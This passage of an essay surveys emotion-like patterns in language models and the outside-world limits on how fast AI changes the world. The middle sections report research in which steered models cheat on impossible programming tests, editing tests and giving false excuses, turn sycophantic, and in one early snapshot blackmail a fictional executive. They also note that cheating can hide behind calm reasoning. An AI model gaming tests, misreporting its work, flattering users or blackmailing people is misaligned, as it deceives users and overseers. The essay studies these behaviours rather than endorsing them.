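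Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent in a digital environment can be intelligent without any grasp of the physical world, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment. But they concede more than their title suggests. They say a machine could learn about gravity from video, but extremely inefficiently, and that a body may be the only practical way to learn it. They also expect AI to arise first in systems with bodies. They reject claim (a) but accept a strong version of claim (c), that intelligence without a body is possible but takes longer or costs more.

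That concession matters for superintelligence, whose definition covers nearly all fields of interest, including surgery, nursing, cooking and building. A machine that mastered only its digital environment could be intelligent by Ma and Narayanan's definition and still be far worse at plumbing than a good plumber.

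## From 2023: emotion-like states in language models and their effect on performance

Language models have no heartbeat or hormones, but they learn from text written by people who have both. Someone's fear or anger affects what they write next, so a model that learns to predict text might also learn to track the writer's emotion, and perhaps to act on it. Researchers looked for signs of this first in models' behavior and later in their internal activity.

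### Emotional wording in prompts

*Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) claimed that models do better when a request includes an emotional phrase, such as "This is very important to my career". The gains did not build up when the researchers combined phrases into ten pairs and tested them on seven tasks. The best single phrase already had a perfect score on three tasks, and a pair beat it on only one of the other four. This suggests that certain phrases happened to suit certain tasks, rather than working like extra motivation.

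In later tests, emotional prompts had little effect on accuracy. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise in front of each question. On school arithmetic, four models got between 93.9% and 95.0% of the questions right without the added sentence. Adding it raised a model's score by at most 0.5 percentage points and lowered it by at most 1.8. Paraphrasing the question lowered scores more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The effect of emotion varied more on questions about social situations, but no single emotion consistently helped.

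Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to pick an emotion for each question, and this gave more reliable gains than using one emotion throughout. Particular emotions may help the model with particular questions. But small changes in wording can also change a model's answer, so the program may have learnt only which wording worked best for each question. Letting it choose among six unemotional sentences would help to separate the two explanations.

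Emotional wording has a clearer effect on advice. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found that positive wording made answers more accurate but also more sycophantic. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models with users who were about to make a premature decision. The average score for endorsing the decision rose from 27.9 to 41.8 when users expressed distress, although the facts stayed the same. It rose by 25.2 points for Gemini Pro but hardly changed for Claude Opus, so not all models share the weakness. A model that endorses a rash decision because the user is upset gives worse advice, even if it still does arithmetic equally well.

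### Tests of emotional intelligence

In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported in *Communications Psychology* that six language models averaged 81% on five standard tests of emotional intelligence. People had averaged 56% in the tests' original validation studies. A question might describe a colleague who has missed a promotion and ask what she feels, or what would help her most. The models had evidently learnt a good deal about how emotions arise and how people can handle them.

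Such questions describe the situation in words and offer a choice of answers. They don't test the ability to notice that a silent colleague is upset, decide whether to speak to her, and stay reasonable if she starts to shout. Damasio's patient Elliot also gave sensible answers to the social problems psychologists described to him. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when its own task goes wrong.

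### Patterns for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They looked for a pattern of activity, called a vector, for each of 171 emotion words:

1. **Writing.** For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, speech and thoughts, without naming it.
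2. **Recording.** The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity, which is a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. They averaged these lists over each story, leaving out the opening, where the emotion might not yet be clear.
3. **Subtracting.** They averaged the results for all the stories about one emotion, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. This left what was distinctive about that emotion.
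4. **Cleaning.** They removed the main patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral conversations.

If the activity consisted of only two numbers, they might average 5 and 2 in stories about desperation, and 3 and 2 over all the stories. The "desperate" vector would then be the difference, (2, 0). Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activity, or subtracting one, while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes.

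The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote cheerfully that some Tylenol had taken away all their pain, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as happy.

The vectors also differed from one another in much the way people say emotions do. They differed most between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and also between intense and quiet ones. Their positions correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81 and of intensity at 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because even simple word statistics show a similar structure.

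A functional emotion is an internal state that shapes a model's behaviour as an emotion would. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model with a method actor, whose beliefs about what a character feels affect the performance. The character is the helpful assistant that Anthropic trains the model to play.

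### Preferences among 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect choices by listing 64 activities and asking the model which it preferred in every possible pair, in both orders. They used the answers to calculate an Elo score, a rating best known from chess, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

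The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. By the Elo formula used in chess, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% of them after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed each vector's original association with the scores.

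This is good evidence that the vectors help determine the model's stated preference between activities. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it could choose its work freely, since it only had to pick option A or B. The steering was also five times as strong as the strongest steering in the experiments on cheating.

### Desperation, calm and cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing the task the measure was meant to capture. Sofroniew and colleagues studied it with seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so the model could either admit this or cheat.

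In one task, it had to write a program that adds up a list of 100,000 numbers in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The best honest method took about five times as long. But the numbers in the test lists happened to rise in equal steps, and the total of such a list follows from a formula:

total = (how many numbers ÷ 2) × (first number + last number)

In one steered run, the model wrote a program that checked whether the first ten numbers were evenly spaced and, if so, used the formula. For the numbers from 1 to 100, it would correctly give 50 × 101 = 5,050. If someone replaced the 50 in that list with 999, the true total would be 5,999, but the program would still give 5,050.

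Without steering, the model cheated on this task in 30% of attempts. It cheated every time when the researchers steered it moderately towards "desperate" or away from "calm", and never when they steered it the other way. Stronger steering had these approximate effects over all seven tasks:

| Vector | Cheating when steered away from it | Cheating when steered towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 5% | 70% |
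| Calm | 65% | 10% |

The "desperate" vector also became active without steering. In one attempt at the list task, its activity rose as the tests kept failing and the model began to consider the shortcut, then fell once the tests passed. However, the steering results do not show how much of the model's cheating the vector causes when the model is not steered.

When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", its written reasoning became agitated and included capital letters and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering towards "desperate" could increase cheating while the reasoning still read as calm and methodical, so a supervisor who read only the text would have had no warning.

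In a separate test on an early, unreleased snapshot of the model, moderate steering towards "desperate" raised the rate at which it blackmailed a fictional executive from 22% to 72%. Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way.

Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test, but with strong steering towards "loving", the model called the ability a profound gift.

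### No lasting mood and no evidence of feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model like the sadness that stays with a person who reads a joke after terrible news. The emotion vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represented the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in a story.

The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. It did much better than chance on conversations like those in its training data. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learnt quirks of that data. A model may not need a lasting emotional state, because it can draw on earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant again. This could produce steady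 behaviour over a whole conversation without anything like a mood persisting between those moments.

The experiments do not show whether the model feels anything, because they measured activity and behaviour, which could be the same with or without experience. The researchers worked for Anthropic, the company that built the model. Outsiders cannot repeat the steering because Anthropic does not release the model's weights, so independent checks have to use other models.

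### Replications and related tests

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the first part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. This version was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories for the replication. The vectors again correlated with human ratings of pleasantness, at 0.72. The correlation for intensity was 0.67, but it appeared only with the full set of emotions and in the later stages of processing, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

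Hollowell also found much of the structure in the fixed lists of numbers that Gemma assigns to words before any further processing. The vectors therefore partly capture how emotional words relate to one another, which a model could learn without using emotion to control anything.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used two smaller models and stories written by those models, so its results do not depend on Claude's way of describing emotion. The correlations for pleasantness reached 0.76 and 0.83. Together, the two replications make it very likely that such patterns are common in language models, but neither tested whether the patterns lead to cheating.

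There is less evidence about the effects of steering. Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, steered three open models towards eight emotions. In one model, the average score for emotional expression rose from 69.5 to 84.2. This confirms that such vectors can change what other models write, but the experiment measured emotional tone, not the quality of decisions. Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, found that steering their company's small security model with emotion vectors raised its scores on guided hacking exercises by at most a few percentage points, and that some steering lowered them sharply.

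*Breaking Bad* (2026) comes closest to testing the result on cheating. It used a vector for a task that is going badly, rather than one for an emotion word. On one impossible programming task, the model cheated in 41% of attempts without steering, 75% with mild steering towards the vector and 87% when the steering was twice as strong. When the researchers steered away from the vector, the model still cheated in some attempts, but in the others it kept submitting honest corrections until it reached the limit.

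The model cheated by changing the test and giving an excuse, such as a supposed typing error. Throughout the moderate range of steering, it recognised that the tests were impossible even as its rate of cheating rose from 39% to 97%, so it was not cheating because it misunderstood the task. *Breaking Bad* attributes this effect to a change in persistence rather than mere desperation. The "desperate" vector may work partly in the same way, since people in stories about desperation are usually in situations that are going badly.

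### Learnt from people, used without a body

These results can be read as supporting Mitchell's doubt that anyone could separate intelligence from emotion, because the models acquired emotion-like control along with competence by learning from people. Sofroniew and colleagues found largely similar emotional patterns in Sonnet 4.5 before and after its training as an assistant, which suggests that most of them came from predicting human text. The later training mainly changed how active the patterns were, strengthening gloomy and reflective ones and weakening playful and enthusiastic ones.

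However, the models may have these patterns only because they all learnt from human writing, not because competence requires them. The researchers expect models to represent hunger and tiredness too, although nobody thinks that writing good code requires hunger.

Researchers could test whether the patterns are necessary by suppressing them and seeing which abilities suffer. In *Breaking Bad*, very strong steering away from the "going badly" vector made the model treat failed tests as passed, yet it still solved a solvable version of the same task in all 20 attempts. This resembles Elliot, who did well on tests but managed his own affairs poorly. It also fits Simon's idea that emotion interrupts a plan that needs to change. The evidence is only suggestive, because strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways, and an ordinary counter of failed tests might serve the same function as the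 vector.

On the other reading, the results show that emotion-like control needs no body. A pattern linked to an option made the model more or less likely to choose it, which is roughly what Damasio thought a somatic marker does, but it did so without signals from a heart or gut. The model also had nothing to lose in Man and Damasio's sense. The nearest thing it had to a need was a limit on how much text it could process. In one long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when its output mentioned how much of this allowance it had used. Running out would have ended the session without damaging the model.

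A defender of embodiment can answer that the stories conveyed emotion partly through bodily sensations, which the model could describe only because people with bodies had written about trembling hands and tight chests. That is a fair account of where the patterns came from, but it does not show that the model needs a body of its own to use them. The results also do not settle how emotion works in people. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary by a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those of brains.

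The two readings are compatible, since a machine can learn emotion-like control from people and then use it without a body. Both count against the idea that a model trained on human text begins as pure reason. But the steering experiments weaken Mitchell's argument. Researchers made a model much more or less likely to cheat by adding or subtracting one pattern, and it could still write working programs. This is a limited form of the separation she doubted, although nobody has shown that a model could remain as capable with all such patterns removed.

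### Pressure to pass a test

The cheating results matter for optimisation because cheating can raise a model's score while making its work worse. Suppose a company gives a model 100 programming tasks without knowing that 20 of them are impossible, and the model solves the other 80. If it cheats on 5% of the impossible tasks, it passes 81. If it cheats on 70%, it passes 94. A company that selects for the number of tests passed will prefer the second model, even though 14 of its programs do not do what they should. This is an example of Goodhart's law to which an emotion-like state can contribute, because repeated failure can activate the state that makes cheating more likely.

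Calm also made the model more sycophantic, and too little alarm may keep it from noticing failure, so keeping it as calm as possible is not a complete solution. The best level probably depends on the task, as with Doya's settings for learning. That makes the level harder to find but does not limit how well the model can perform, because engineers could adjust it for each situation.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is working and checking its output more carefully when the "desperate" vector becomes very active. They warn against simply punishing displays of negative emotion, which might teach the model to hide the state without removing it. That would be a problem because a model can cheat while its reasoning appears composed, as happened in some of the runs.

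Developers can also change what they reward. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 20 small programming tasks in which one test out of five contradicts the instructions. The researchers recorded whether a model's report mentioned the conflict and whether it stated that every test had passed. If the company in the example gave a point for each working program and each honest report of an impossible task, and nothing for cheating, the first model would score 99 and the second 86. But the company would first have to find out which tasks are impossible, which is easy when researchers designed them that way and much harder in ordinary work.

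## From 2024: the outside world as a limit on the pace of AI progress

Even a very capable AI model would have to wait for cells to grow, chips to arrive and regulators to reply. This limit doesn't depend on any theory of how minds work, because a machine with a body and feelings would wait just as long. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor all accept versions of this argument, but Amodei's conclusions about superintelligence are very different from Narayanan and Kapoor's.

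### Amodei's five factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagined a machine that is better than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to do. He rejected both the idea that such a machine would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add little because data and social factors already limit the pace of progress.

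His argument uses the economists' notion of a marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence stops helping when something else runs short. Amodei listed five things that might:

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time, and many have to follow one another |
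| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Constraints from people | Laws on clinical trials, habits, the behaviour of governments |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy |

The third factor can limit even an extremely capable machine. If small errors in a forecast double every day, a machine that measured the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely could forecast only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

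Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. Intelligent machines could help design a bigger accelerator, or find ways to use cell cultures for experiments that now require live animals. He estimates that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks cleverer researchers would make such discoveries sooner. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system called CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

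Amodei calls these estimates guesses, and the CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. The delay seems avoidable partly because we now know CRISPR was important, but biologists in the 1980s could not know which of their many odd findings would matter. Amodei also doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments and new equipment need several rounds of trial and error.

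### Three months of waiting

Suppose a research project takes ten months, of which people spend seven thinking and three waiting for cells to grow. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 months, which is 2.7 times as fast as before. If the thinking takes no time at all, the project still takes three months, so the most that AI can achieve is a speed-up of 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 times. In general, if w is the share of the time that goes on waiting and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes,

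speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If a project spends 30% of its time waiting, speeding up the rest of its work 100 times instead of 10 times adds little to the overall gain, and speeding it up further adds almost nothing. A single project that now spends more than a tenth of its time waiting could not reach Amodei's tenfold gain unless something reduced the waiting.

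### Ways to wait less

The formula covers one project, but a field has many. Suppose there are 100 promising ideas and enough researchers to pursue ten at a time. At ten months each, they need 100 months. If AI did all the thinking instantly and all 100 projects ran at once, only the three months of experiments would remain, and the field would finish about 33 times as fast. Its laboratories would then be running 100 experiments at once, up from an average of about three, so equipment would probably run short next. Amodei thinks that many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. Where they do, as when someone has to build a microscope before anyone can use it, running projects side by side doesn't help.

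AI could also choose experiments better. If the three months of waiting consist of three one-month rounds, and a better first experiment makes the other two unnecessary, the maximum speed-up rises from 3.3 to 10. Better drugs might also shrink clinical trials. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a large number of patients to detect the benefit. A drug with twice the effect needs roughly a quarter as many.

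A simulation might replace some rounds of experiments, but nobody can write down the rules of a living cell as they can for Go. Biologists would have to build the simulation from measurements and, at least at first, check its results against real cells. Robots could run experiments overnight, although the robots of 2026 still do badly at long household chores. Automation would save the time that people spend handling samples, but it would not make the cells grow faster.

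### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that much of the delay comes after the invention. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Next, individuals start to use the product, for example to make simple apps. Finally, organisations and laws adapt to it.

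They restated the argument in a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, so a machine cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Adoption can be slow even when it takes only a click. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

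A survey in early 2026 found a similar gap among social scientists. Of the 1,260 surveyed, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code (Anthropic, *Coding agents in the social sciences*, 2026). These agents were still new, so the result is evidence that adoption lags behind invention, but not that it will take decades.

The essay also argues that there is a limit to how fast AI itself can develop. In the published debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), Narayanan says that an AI system will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* interprets the essay as saying that each round of progress must wait until people have widely adopted the results of the last.

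Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, replied that practice in games, code and simulations might provide most of the training a system needs. After ten million attempts at video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work rather than ten million. If an organisation could supply 1,000 examples a day, the wait would fall from 27 years to ten days. Narayanan agreed that such transfer, or a convincing enough simulation, would count against his view. He said the most convincing test would be to develop a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games does not meet that test, because playing games is not a real-world skill of that kind.

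### Forecasting with and without superintelligence

Besides predicting delay, Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". One of their reasons is that people extend their abilities beyond what biology provides by mastering tools, including AI, so the human level that a machine has to beat keeps rising. Their view partly resembles Heylighen's idea of a network of people and machines, but he expected the network to be superhuman.

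They also think few real tasks leave a machine as much room to outdo people as chess does. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, because these teams are already close to the irreducible error, the error that even the best possible forecaster would make.

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could know beforehand. Forecasts are often scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. A good team that says 65% scores 0.2125, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Superintelligence would therefore improve on the good team's score by about 1%.

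This caps one kind of performance for people and machines equally, but it is harder to know how close people are to the cap. The writer Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to make human beings as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were talking about trained teams with data and tools, and that evolution did not fix the ability of such teams. Their reply answers the point about evolution but does not show that the teams have reached the limit. Researchers can test the prediction by comparing the scores of AI systems and expert teams on the same questions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the strict speed limits and the claim about superintelligence.

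The argument from tools has a problem if the tools can include the best AI. No machine could then beat people by much, because people could copy its answers. Someone who repeats a chess program's moves plays as well as the program but contributes nothing to the game. The claim that a system greatly exceeds human performance makes sense only if the people it is compared with do not have that system. On this reading, superintelligence is a coherent idea.

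### More code, few more releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is already very useful for one stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

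Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. With agents that work alongside the developer, the increase reached 140%, and with agents that work on their own it reached 180%. The gains were much smaller at later stages:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
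| Commits | 2.8 |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code before it becomes part of a project. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The effect is easiest to see in a simple case with two stages, writing and reviewing, that matter equally and both start at 1. With that elasticity,

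output = (½ × writing⁻³ + ½ × reviewing⁻³)^(−1/3)

If writing doubles and reviewing stays the same, output rises by 21%. If writing becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26%.

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. People also have only so many hours a day to use apps, a limit that programmers cannot remove.

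The study could not measure software quality directly, and it left out programs that companies write for their own use. If each release now contains more improvements than before, counting releases understates the gain. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools and might have done so because they were busy, although the researchers matched them with people who had been equally active.

Randomised trials avoid that problem but have become difficult to run. Demirer and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. METR (2026) reported that its newer data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR thinks the tools probably speed developers up more than before, but it cannot say by how much.

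### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI research seems the field most likely to escape the bottlenecks, because most of the work takes place on computers. Cotra worries that companies will use their AI mainly to improve AI, and that little will change elsewhere until very capable systems arrive all at once. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely, but said that evidence of companies handing broad responsibilities to their own systems would substantially change his views.

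In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when such research would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. In their models, machines able to design better machines are not enough for an intelligence explosion, because improvements may become harder to find. Good had assumed that such machines would be enough.

Suppose that algorithms have reached a level of 100 and gain 10 points a year, which is growth of 10%. When they reach 200, they must gain more than 20 points a year for growth to have sped up. A doubling of the level must therefore more than double the yearly gain. Economists express this with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The condition is

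direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

The direct effect measures how existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. The term in brackets is the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make better models, which then help to find better algorithms. With invented figures of 0.4 for the direct effect and 0.5 and 0.8 for the two parts of the feedback, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If models became more useful to researchers and the 0.8 rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up by itself.

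Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate from real data, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point compounds to a fourfold increase in productivity, while a 9% gain compounds to a 2.4-fold increase. They conclude that AI research is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration now. But the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will soon reach 15%.

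They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Demirer and colleagues' results show how much of such a gain can disappear before the work is finished. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish better measures, including the share of technical advances that AI produces. Even that share would be easy to misread, because if AI did 90% of the work and people took as long as before on the rest, research could become at most ten times as fast.

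AI research also depends on the physical world. A laboratory with more ideas than its chips can test at once must wait to test the rest, and more chips require factories, electricity and money. People may remain necessary if AI lacks the judgement to choose good research questions. Even if AI greatly speeds up its own improvement, it might get better at the kind of optimisation that AI research needs without improving as much at other valuable work.

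The speed of progress alone does not show whether the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a similar model that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates. Amplification can end if research becomes hard enough. When organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can cross the threshold even if no single organisation does.

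### Speed and level

A delay changes when machines reach a given level of ability but does not cap that level. If each generation of machines improves on the last by the same percentage, as in Chalmers's argument, spending a year building and testing each one slows growth without stopping it. If the gains halve each time, intelligence levels off even if each generation takes only a second. Waiting time by itself therefore supports claim (c), that intelligence takes longer or costs more to reach. Claim (b), that intelligence stops at some level, depends on shrinking gains or tasks with an irreducible error.

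Amodei's argument is almost entirely about speed. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, probably with its own help, while other factors limit how fast it changes the world. Narayanan and Kapoor make claims about more than speed, but the evidence of slow adoption supports only their forecast of gradual change. They do not say that progress will stop at the world they describe, and they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. As oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, gradual change would not make AI an ordinary technology, since a transformation can arrive slowly and still be unlike earlier ones.

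For a task with a deadline, however, a limit on speed also limits what a machine can achieve. If a cure needs three more years of trials, no amount of intelligence will get it to a patient who has one year to live, unless someone finds a way to shorten the trials.
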